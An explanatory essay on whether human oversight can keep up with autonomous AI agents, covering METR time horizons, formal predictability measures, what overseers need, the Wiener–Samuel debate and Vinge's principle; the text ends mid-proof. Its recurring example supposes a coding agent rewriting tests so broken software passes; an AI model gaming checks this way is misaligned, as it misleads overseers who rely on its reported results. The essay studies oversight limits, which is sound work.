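# Whether human oversight can keep pace as machines act more on their own and become harder to predict

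## What autonomy, predictability and oversight mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people observe an AI system, understand what they observe, judge it, and can intervene before it does harm. Somebody has to be able to correct a complicated machine because nobody can write down in advance everything it should do. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener doubted that people could correct a fast machine that learns in time, because they might not understand what it was doing until it had done it.

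The doubt became practical when AI agents arrived. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions with software tools. Someone who asks a chatbot a question can read the answer before acting on it, but an agent edits files, runs programs and sends messages itself, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone sees them.

Suppose part of a company's software is broken and fails some of its tests, which are small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should. Before going home, a programmer tells a coding agent to make the failing tests pass. Overnight the agent takes 400 actions. It opens files, changes a few lines, runs the tests, reads the error messages, installs a missing package and tries again. In the morning every test passes. The agent may have repaired the software, or it may have rewritten the tests so that broken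 software passes them. The programmer has to find out which happened, because the programmer is the overseer, the person responsible for watching the system, judging its conduct and stopping or correcting it.

### Autonomy

Autonomy is how much a system decides and does without a person's approval. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes autonomous systems as ones that carry out core tasks normally requiring human judgment, with no human input or oversight at the time. This definition works for a weapon, where the main question is whether a person makes the decision to fire. It is too coarse for the coding agent, because the programmer has at least three separate settings to choose.

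A coding agent's autonomy depends partly on how long it runs before a person looks at its work, which could be ten actions or 400. It also depends on what the agent is allowed to use. A programmer may confine it to the files of one project, or may let it install packages, reach the internet and use the programmer's own passwords as well. A third factor is how often the agent needs approval, which ranges from every command to never.

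These settings vary independently, and the length of the run is not always the most important. An agent that works for two minutes with permission to change the live customer database can do far more damage than one that works all night, without approvals, on a sealed copy of the project, where the worst it can do is ruin the copy. Calling one agent "more autonomous" than another is therefore incomplete without saying in which respect.

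Wood and Rebera hold that a machine only executes processes, so they would not say that the agent "decides" anything. A deleted file is gone whichever word is right, so the overseer has the same problem.

### Capability, and what METR's time horizon measures

Capability is what a system could do if people let it. A very capable model has almost no autonomy if it can only exchange text with a user and has no access to files, the internet or anything else. A thermostat can do very little, yet it runs for years without anyone approving what it does.

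People often mix the two up when they read the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then has the agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as the human time rises. In symbols:

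P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as t increases, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which that probability is one half.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone, an interpretation METR expressly rejects. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Adding up small jobs doesn't lengthen a horizon either, since METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The coding agent's night of 400 actions could be work that would take a person three days, or half an hour's work attempted badly again and again, and the running time doesn't show which. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on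 Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review attributed the frequent misreadings of METR's chart to the complexity of the measures behind it.

The latest estimates come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated METR's results with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

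The working-week figure calls for some caution. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The task suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, had 228 tasks. An estimated 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports the resulting estimate of the horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November tasks include more long ones, but Faisal notes that most of their human times are also estimates.

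The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more certain than their absolute length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a forty-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than the tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

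Horizons also vary by type of task. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because the models are poor at interpreting images. Horizons also seem to be shorter for messy real work. Ramez Naam, an author and investor whom Faisal cites, used internal data published by Google and OpenAI to calculate that the horizon on real tasks at 80% reliability was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI.

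People decide how much autonomy an agent has when they set its permissions; none of these numbers determines it. A longer horizon makes it more tempting to let an agent run overnight. But on tasks as long as its 50% horizon, an agent fails as often as it succeeds, and whoever relies on it would like to know beforehand which tasks will fail.

### Predictability

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as how well anyone can say what a given AI system will do, whether the results are right or wrong. Under this definition, a result can follow logically from the way the system works and still be unpredictable if no one could have foreseen it when the system went into use. They add that a system with no design errors can still produce results that are formally correct but unwanted. The rewritten tests are an example, since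 they passed, as the programmer had asked.

Predicting an agent's behavior can mean several things. Action prediction means forecasting its individual steps, such as which file it will open first or what it will type at step 37. Outcome prediction means forecasting where those steps will lead, such as whether the tests will pass by morning with nothing else broken. Forecasting a particular failure is harder than forecasting the overall success rate. A programmer may know from experience that the agent succeeds on nine jobs out of ten but have no idea which job will fail, or what state the project will be in afterwards.

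Someone who can predict the outcome of a system's work may be unable to predict its individual actions, and vice versa. The programmer probably could not name any of the 400 actions in advance, but might still be justifiably confident about the outcome. With a simple script that deletes every file older than thirty days, anyone can predict each action, but the office may still lose its only copy of a contract because nobody thought about what the folder contained.

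*Predictable artificial intelligence*, by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, gives the fullest formal treatment and defines predictability in terms of outcomes. It is the extent to which one can anticipate "key validity indicators", meaning measurable results such as performance and safety. They argue that predicting every action of a self-driving car is impossible, and pointless because people want the car to find its own way. Passengers need to know whether it will get them there safely. The argument relies partly on a distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that no amount of study removes, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited information or modelling and can be reduced. Uncertainty about a car's exact path is mostly the first kind, effectively, because the path depends on what every other driver and pedestrian does. Whether the car arrives safely depends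 much less on those details.

Their main illustration has six self-driving systems, A to F, on roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. Each succeeds on 62.5% of journeys. How winding the road is predicts car A's success quite well, and fog does the same for car B. Predicting the success of cars C and D takes both features. No simple combination of the two works for E and F, and there may be no pattern to find. An evaluation that reports averages would rank the six cars equal, but the owner of car A can check a map and leave the car at home when a journey is likely to fail, which the owner of car E has no simple way to predict.

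Zhou and colleagues turn this into a quantity, the unpredictability Q:

Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

In the formula, p̂ is a forecast of the validity V of the result, given the task i, the system s and the user u. The actual result is v, and S is a penalty for the gap between it and the forecast. E averages the penalty over all the cases that come up. F is the set of practical forecasting methods, and "min" is the lowest average penalty that any of them achieves. Unpredictability is thus the error that remains even with the best practical method.

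A common choice for S is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Someone who knows only the average forecasts 62.5% before every journey and scores 0.234 (0.625 × 0.375² + 0.375 × 0.625²). A simple forecaster can hardly do better with cars E and F. If the winding roads fully explained car A's failures, though, a forecaster with a map would score close to 0 for that car.

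METR's curve is a forecaster of this type, but its only feature is human working time, and more information about the tasks could improve its predictions a lot. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A forecaster who gives every one of these tasks a 50% chance scores 0.25, while one who knew which tasks belonged to which third would score about 0.08. Most of the apparent chance in that agent's 50% was therefore ignorance about the tasks, which can be reduced.

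A predictable system can still perform badly. Zhou and colleagues point out that a classifier that sends every complaint to the wrong department is as predictable as one that is always right. Their further claim, that developers should put predictability ahead of performance, therefore seems too strong. Overseers want a large range of jobs on which success is likely and foreseeable, which requires both performance and predictability.

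A second difficulty is that the framework needs a definition of success before any forecasting starts. If the programmer defines success as "all tests pass", a forecaster could predict success almost perfectly and still give no warning of the night the agent rewrites the tests.

#### Predictable to whom, and by when

Because the definition depends on the set F, a system's degree of predictability varies with the observer and the budget. The programmer, the company that trained the model and a statistical program with records of ten thousand earlier runs may all give different forecasts for the same night, and some will be better than others.

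Ordinary users seem to be bad at predicting when an AI system will succeed. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments in which Dreyfuss and Raux asked people to make such predictions. Participants judged the system as they would a person, so one mistake on a question they found easy made them distrust it, and one success on a hard question made them trust it too much. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, roughly what they would have scored by answering "fifty-fifty" every time, compared with 0.15 for a calibrated predictor.

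Trained programs can usefully forecast a model's failures on routine jobs. In another study that Zhou and colleagues describe, researchers trained a small model to forecast where versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would fail at reformatting data. Rejecting the jobs with a forecast chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. GPT-3's own confidence was a slightly better guide, but it was available only after running GPT-3. Reformatting data is very different from taking 400 actions in a live project, so the result shows that the method can work but not how widely it applies.

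People can also try to predict a system's behavior by examining its internal workings, and again, how well this works depends on who is looking. Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from those that are opaque in principle. A large model may be opaque in practice even to an expert who could follow any one part of it, because it has too many connections to go through and the developer may retrain it within weeks, before anyone has finished. A system is opaque in principle if nobody, including its developers, is in a position to understand it, for example because it can rewrite its own program while it runs.

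Similarly, a forecast that someone could make in principle is useful to an overseer only if it arrives while the overseer can still change something. The programmer could run a copy of the agent on a copy of the project to see how the night might go, but this would take about as long as the night itself, and the agent may act differently the second time.

When a delivery robot loses a parcel, the key question for Zhou and colleagues is whether anyone could have anticipated it. They treat explaining the failure afterwards as a separate field of research. Explanations help people design the next system and may help a court, but they do not undo the failure. People can also check a finished result before it takes effect, as when the programmer reads the agent's changes in the morning and only then adds them to the company's product. Such a check is easier than a forecast because the result is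 there to look at, but it is possible only when there is a gap between the result and its effects. The programmer has this gap because the agent changes only a copy of the code, whereas a message to a customer cannot be checked this way once the agent has sent it.

### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs five things: foresight or early notice, time, attention and skill, understanding, and sound judgement about goals. To see the part each one plays, suppose the coding agent, at its 212th action of the night, is about to delete a folder that looks like clutter but holds the only copy of some customer records.

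The programmer might have foreseen, the evening before, that an agent working on a messy project could delete things. Failing that, an alarm has to go off when the agent tries, early enough for a person to wake up, read the message and press stop before the deletion happens. That person has to pay attention to the alarm and still know the project well enough to recognise the folder's name. The programmer must also understand what the deletion is for and how it follows from the 211 actions before it, or a harmless clean-up and a disaster will look alike. And somebody has to judge whether passing tests are worth any risk to the records, and whether they were the right thing to ask for in the first place.

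Strength in one of these can sometimes make up for weakness in another. A programmer who foresaw the deletion could have withheld permission to delete, and would then not have needed to react quickly at three in the morning. A backup also reduces the need for speed, because it leaves time to undo the damage. But more time does not help an overseer who cannot understand what is on the screen, and one who is quick, alert and expert but wants the wrong thing will approve the wrong actions.

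Wood and Rebera's argument rests mainly on judgement. A targeting system may correctly identify enemy combatants as lawful targets but miss the reasons a soldier should hold fire. They contend that AI systems cannot have this kind of insight because nobody can write it down as rules, and if anyone could, engineers would likely have built it into the machine already. This argument is weaker against systems that learn from data, which pick up much that nobody wrote down as rules. It has some support as a description of current AI systems. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new evaluations for its researchers, and Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. But according to Faisal, METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the same task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

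Discussions of oversight often describe the overseer's position rather than their abilities. A person is *in the loop* if the system needs that person's approval to continue, as when the programmer confirms each command. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts without waiting for approval while the person watches and can intervene, as when the programmer follows the agent's actions on a screen with a stop button at hand. When the person is *out of the loop*, the system acts with nobody approving or watching. The programmer asleep at home is out of the loop, even if the company's paperwork lists a responsible human and the stop button works.

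Wood and Rebera argue that a person in or on the loop does not necessarily have control, for reasons that largely match the needs above. The person may understand the system or its effects poorly, be unable to follow all the relevant steps, or be too slow, as anyone would be in high-frequency trading. They may also have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

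A human overseer still makes a difference when they are able to notice an error and stop it. Wood and Rebera imagine security staff who use an opaque program to pick out possible threats on video. The program flags an unarmed person, an error nobody could have predicted. A staff member looks at the footage, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. If the same program steers a weapon that selects and engages targets beyond the range of its operator's connection, the error is just as unpredictable, but nobody can halt the attack once it has begun.

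## Wiener's warning of 1960 and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in living things and machines. In December 1959 he lectured in Chicago on the consequences of automation, and the journal *Science* printed a version the following May. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody put it in. People who believed this tended to conclude that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. His argument against them has five steps:

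1. Machines that learn can go beyond some of their designers' limits.
2. People may be able to understand everything such a machine does, but not necessarily in the time it takes to do it.
3. When a machine works out part of its own program, its designer and operator lose sight of many of the steps by which it reaches a result.
4. People can intervene usefully only if they have information as well as a working switch.
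5. If a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to intervene, its users need to be sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want.

His main evidence was a program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. Samuel published a refutation in *Science* that September.

### A program that beat its programmer

Samuel's program played checkers (draughts) and improved with practice. It looked some moves ahead, as a person does, and scored the positions it found. It could not play perfectly by following every line of play to the end, because a game involves about 10^40 possible choices, according to Burck (1964) in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*

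Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, a short book he finished in 1963, explains how a program of this type learns. It gives each possible move a figure of merit, which might combine command (how many squares the player controls), mobility (how many moves the player can choose from) and the number of pieces:

merit = a × command + b × mobility + c × pieces

Suppose the weights a, b and c, for command, mobility and pieces, start at 9, 4 and 4. The program must choose between a move that gains one unit of command and a move that gains two units of mobility and a piece. The moves score 9 and 12, so it chooses the second. After a series of games, it uses its record to look for weights that would have given higher scores to the positions that led to wins. If it arrives at 10, 3 and 2, the same moves score 10 and 8, so it now chooses the first. This change comes from the games the program happened to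 play, not from anyone's decision. An opponent's trick for beating the program may no longer work a week later.

Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat the people who had written them. He concluded that the programs had escaped their makers' "completely effective control".

The program was less impressive than this suggests. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel rated a version that learned by memorising positions as a "better-than-average novice". The program was a research milestone but never lived up to its billing, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Samuel was no expert at checkers either, and Wiener later acknowledged that Samuel could beat the program again after some instruction and practice, although Burck describes the program as winning consistently in 1964. Still, one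 case is enough to show that a machine can outdo its designer at something.

Losing to his program did not mean that Samuel had lost control of it. He wanted it to win, and he could switch the computer off whenever he liked. He could not predict its next move, but he knew that the move would be legal and that, after the program had practiced enough, he would probably lose. This combination of unpredictable actions and a fairly predictable outcome is not dangerous by itself.

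### Understanding that comes too late

Wiener conceded that people may be able to understand the behavior of any machine they can build "sooner or later", but this might take as long as the machine's whole run, or years, or generations. A machine can outpace people's understanding just by being faster and more precise within a limited range of tasks, even if it is no more intelligent than they are. By the time somebody works out what was wrong with its method, the task may be long finished and the criticism useless. Wiener compared this to driving a car, which may hit a wall before the driver can react to what they see and stop. To prevent disasters, people's understanding of their machines would have to improve in step with the machines' performance.

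Learning makes a program harder to understand. The programmer of a checkers program with fixed weights knows why it prefers each move. If the program also revises its weights, its preferences depend on a record of many games. A designer can add a further level, at which the program improves how it revises the weights. Each new level draws on a longer stretch of the past and puts the designer's decisions further from the individual move. Wiener argued that, as a result, designers and operators no longer effectively understand many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions, or the tactical purpose of many of its operations. They may then not foresee harm outside the game in time to prevent it.

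Samuel's checkers program gives this claim only weak support. He could have printed out the weights and seen which had gone up. He might not have known why the new weights won more games, but he knew what each one stood for. Today's large AI models have billions of unlabeled weights set by automatic training, so the claim fits them far better.

Wiener did not expect machines to overtake people at everything. The brain can modify itself into what is effectively a new machine, which he thought made it far better at control in "the higher areas of logic". He expected the brain to remain superior at some level for a long time, though that level might keep rising. It did rise, for example in chess, where some of his friends expected a program of master strength within 10 to 25 years and one arrived in 1983. But an advantage at the highest level may not help an overseer much, because someone who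 can judge a strategy better than the machine, but needs a week to do so, cannot stop a machine that carries it out in a second.

### Why a switch is not enough

In *Cybernetics* (second edition, 1961), Wiener wrote that he had often heard the objection that people can turn a dangerous machine off. He answered that to do so effectively, they must know whether the danger point has come, and that having built the machine does not guarantee they will know.

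In his 1960 article, Wiener explains this with a disease. Human action depends on feedback, meaning that people continually adjust what they do based on information about the results. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand up, because the muscles and tendons send no signals about the body's position. Wiener thought that ataxia could be as disabling as paralysis. An overseer who has a working stop button but no usable picture of what the machine is doing is in a similar position.

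He also imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The factory fills warehouses with bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner had time to think, and any employee could have shut the factory down, but the losses grew faster than news of the poor sales arrived. "Too fast" in this argument therefore has to mean faster than people get information. Wiener generalised the problem to any two controllers that act together on very different time scales, whichever is slower. The same mismatch later appeared in market crashes.

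The sorcerer's apprentice in Goethe's poem has a different problem. He enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. He knows he is about to drown, so he has enough warning, but he does not know the spell that ends the enchantment. Wiener noted that if the boy had had to look for it in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it. In Wiener's version in *Cybernetics*, the boy breaks the broomstick in two and both halves go on carrying water. An overseer therefore has to know which intervention will work, as well as when to make it.

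Limits set in advance are an exception that Wiener did not discuss, because they work without any information about what the machine is currently doing. The owner could have had the factory halt after every ten thousand bottles until somebody ordered more. Such stops require foresight, and they also interrupt a lot of harmless work. So the claim about information holds for interventions that respond to a particular danger, which are what people have in mind when they say they can always turn the machine off.

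### The purpose put into the machine

If nobody can intervene once a machine has started, everything its users care about has to be in the instructions. Wiener wrote that users had better be quite sure the purpose they put in is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's most serious example is a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Its makers could not train it on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the methods of war would change before the experience had accumulated. They would have to use war games, which have rules for scoring a victory. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that counts as a victory under the rules but destroys the country. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World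 Report, Wiener said he instead wanted systems that would tell people what would happen if they pushed the button under many different circumstances, and above all when not to push it.

Wiener also used old stories about magic to make this point, though some fit it better than others. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes on a charm for £200. An official from his son's factory then reports that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. In this reading, the charm has no malice or plan of its own and grants the wish exactly as the father worded it. The genie in the *Arabian Nights* fits less well because he has a purpose of his own. He has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him, so a better-worded wish would not help.

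Wiener's comparison with slavery is ambiguous in a similar way. People want a slave to be intelligent enough to help and also to be obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener supposed that many a clever Greek slave must have dominated a duller Roman master. If the comparison depends on the slave having wishes that conflict with the master's, it applies only to machines that have wishes. But it can also describe delegation. A helper is useful largely because it finds means that its master would not have thought of, and a master who insists on approving each of them loses most of the benefit. A programmer who lets a coding agent take 400 actions overnight gives up approving each one to get that benefit, whether or not the agent wants anything.

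### Samuel's refutation

In the extract given in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel replied, "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic." He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, only what people put in comes out. In his view, any intentions it seems to have were either specified in advance by the programmer or derived from those by the programmer's rules. To believe otherwise, he said, one must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

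Samuel did not think that learning changed any of this. Burck reports that he expected programs to modify their own rules, modify the way they modified them, and even design more powerful machines. But people would first have to show the machine how to proceed, which would take more understanding than they had. Samuel thought it took more intelligence, or at least more understanding, to teach a machine to be intelligent than the machine would then display. This is his best argument against Wiener. If nobody can build a capable machine without first understanding how it will do its work, that understanding cannot come too late, because people must have it before the machine runs.

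Samuel also had a good explanation for losing to his program at checkers. He told anyone who thought it superior to man that it used no information or technique that people lacked. It had a perfect memory, great accuracy and enough speed to do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. This undermines Wiener's argument in *God and Golem, Inc.* that Samuel should have had no difficulty beating the machine if he had foreseen all of its new habits. Samuel could have foreseen them all and still lost to a faster player, just as someone who understands multiplication completely will lose a race against a calculator.

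But with this explanation, Samuel also concedes Wiener's point about time. If the analysis behind a move would take a person years, even the programmer cannot check that move before the program makes it. Burck describes a warning by David Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, that military computers would react so quickly that the people nominally in charge would have no time to judge anything. Burck answered that military and computer experts were already studying the problem.

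### Lovelace and Turing on surprise

Samuel's position was older than electronic computers. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

The British mathematician Alan Turing answered her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought people who denied that machines could surprise us mistakenly assumed, as philosophers and mathematicians often do, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. The rules of checkers fit on a page, but Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues did not prove until 2007, in *Checkers Is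 Solved*, that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

Turing's surprise is compatible with Samuel's claim that everything comes from the program, because a result can follow entirely from what the programmer wrote and still surprise the programmer. *Machine Intentions* sets out a modern version of Samuel's view, on which a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's. This version explicitly allows for behavior that surprises the designer. But Turing's kind of surprise would disappear with enough calculation, and Wiener asked whether anyone could finish the calculation before the machine acted.

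Turing also anticipated the worry that learning hides a machine's reasoning. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it, but might still predict its behavior to some extent. Schoolteachers routinely do this with pupils. Wiener inferred rather quickly that people who don't understand the stages of a machine's reasoning won't foresee its harmful effects, and Turing's remark shows that this inference needs evidence.

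Not all researchers shared Samuel's view of originality. In *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, a history of pattern recognition research in the early 1950s, Mendon-Plasek finds that people in the field often justified machine learning on the grounds that it seemed capable of originality.

### Where a machine's aims come from

Even if Samuel was right that a machine's aims all come from its programmer, the bottle factory still goes wrong. Its owner asks for maximum output, which implies ordering more glass, running at night and filling another warehouse. These are all subsidiary intentions in Samuel's sense, and together they bankrupt the owner. Similarly, a coding agent that rewrites the tests may be pursuing the programmer's own instruction to make them pass. Tracing the aim back to a person may settle who is to blame, but it doesn't give that person more time to intervene or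 a better view of what is happening.

Wiener and Samuel agreed more on this than their quarrel suggests. Asked in 1964 about machines that might become smarter than people, Wiener told U.S. News & World Report that a bad outcome would be suicide, not assassination. He thought that the main danger was intellectual laziness, and that machines would not declare war unless people created a setup in which they could. In an earlier paper, he had described the dangers of machines as those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which also fits the bottle factory. Samuel (1981) quoted this description and thought it still valid.

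Samuel's argument that understanding must come first is a more direct challenge, but whether it holds depends on how people build machines. It was largely true of his own program, because he had written both its method of play and its method of learning. He recognised one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of its makers. Researchers were already experimenting with networks of artificial neurons that strengthened their own connections after a success. But Burck reports that Samuel thought building a reasonable facsimile of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

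Nobody has built a facsimile of the brain, but today's AI models descend from those networks. Their developers write the training procedure, and the training produces most of what the models can do. The models can write working programs and explain jokes, though their developers did not have to understand these skills in the detail that Samuel thought necessary. He could still say that people specified the procedure, but not that they must have understood a skill before the machine had it.

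### Which of Wiener's claims need evidence

Parts of Wiener's argument are true by definition, so no experiment could overturn them. Whether other parts are true depends on the machine, the people and the task.

| Wiener's claim | What is true by logic or definition | What needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning machines go beyond their designers | Having built something does not imply being better at its task | Which machines do so, and at what; checkers supplied an early case |
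| Understanding may come too late | Being able to understand something eventually does not imply understanding it in time | How long understanding takes, and how long the machine takes to do harm |
| Automatic programming hides the stages | If the machine sets its own weights, the designer did not choose them | Whether people can recover the reasons by study, or predict well without them |
| Intervention needs information | Nobody can respond to a danger without some sign of it | Whether overseers get the sign early enough, and whether limits set in advance would do instead |
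| The purpose must be the right one | If nobody can correct the machine, mistakes in its purpose go uncorrected | Whether its actions really are too fast and irrevocable to correct |

The last claim is conditional, so people can avoid its requirement by slowing the machine down, keeping its actions reversible, or not using it for that job. Otherwise, they need to know what they want precisely enough to write it down, an ability Wiener elsewhere called know-what.

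Samuel eventually offered the historical record as evidence. In comments on Wiener's work that he sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, he accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and called it ironic that Wiener had died before he could see that his fears were "largely unjustified". Two uneventful decades do count against anyone who expected a disaster soon, but Wiener had given no date. By Samuel's own account, computers in those years were used mainly to store and process information, and a person usually read the output and then decided what to do. Wiener's 1960 warning was about machines that learn and then act by themselves, too quickly for anyone to step in, and in 1981 few such machines existed to judge it by.

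## The argument that a more capable agent cannot be predicted

Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build. According to a later argument, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, they still could not predict exactly what a sufficiently capable machine would do, even if they had built it and knew its purpose. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge recalling that he never wrote his planned story about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To describe what such a character would do, Vinge would have had to think of it himself.

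Vinge's principle is the claim that no one can predict exactly what an agent will do in a domain where it is more capable than they are. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted each of its moves.

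Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* attaches two conditions to this argument. First, the domain must be too complicated for perfect play. An adult who knows the basic strategy of tic-tac-toe plays perfectly, so no machine can outplay them. Second, the forecaster must work without a machine's help, because someone with a second Deep Blue could give it the same position and see its move.

Deep Blue's programmers knew how it chose its moves and that it would play to win. As they made it stronger, they could be more confident of the result but were less able to predict its next move.

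### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, asked in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) what it means to believe that a chess player is strong without being able to predict their moves. A weak player guessing Kasparov's next move can only choose the best move they can find, and they would guess the same move for an ordinary grandmaster. Believing that Kasparov is the better player therefore changes only their forecast of who will win, not their forecast of any single move.

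Arbital makes this more precise with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for every legal move. If there are 20 and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities, so your forecast of its next move is the same as your forecast of Deep Blue's.

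You should expect to lose to Deep Blue but do well against RandomBlue. Suppose that in a typical position you put 90% on moves that look sound to you and 10% on moves that look like blunders, in case Deep Blue sees something you have missed. RandomBlue will then play an apparent blunder about one turn in ten. Its chance of avoiding them all over 40 moves is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%, and most of the apparent blunders it plays will be real ones.

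An unexpected move should also raise your estimate of your chances against RandomBlue and lower it against Deep Blue. RandomBlue draws its moves at random, so a move you thought unlikely is probably a bad one. Deep Blue makes such a move only if it has rated that move above all the others, including the one you thought best, so it has probably found something good that you overlooked.

This difference is possible only because your computing power is limited. In principle, the probabilities of the moves fix the probability of the result:

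P(Deep Blue wins) = sum, over every game it wins, of P(move 1) × P(move 2, given move 1) × P(move 3, given moves 1 and 2) × …

A forecaster with unlimited computing power could work out this sum. If the forecaster gave both opponents the same probabilities for every move in every line of play, the sums would also be the same, and it would be inconsistent to expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. The forecaster would see that the listed probabilities make Deep Blue lose far too often, and would revise them until the forecasts of the moves and the winner agreed. Real forecasters can't do this, because chess has something like 10^120 possible games. They forecast the move from their own chess skill and the winner from Deep Blue's record, without checking whether the two forecasts are consistent.

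Deep Blue once behaved rather like RandomBlue. According to Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014), outside analysts of the 1997 match could not agree whether one mysterious move was weak or subtly strategic. The programmers eventually found that a bug had stopped the computer from choosing the move it had calculated to be best. In a radio essay, Boyd (2015) cites the writer Nate Silver's view that Kasparov took the odd move as a sign of superior intelligence. Kasparov's inference was reasonable, since a strong player's surprising moves are usually good. An overseer who has learned to trust a capable agent will tend to make the same inference about its strange actions, and will let the occasional fault through.

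### Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned Vinge's principle into a proof. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict precisely and consistently which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. The proof concerns a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person:

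1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the superintelligence's decisions.
2. The person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition nobody is, so the supposition is false.

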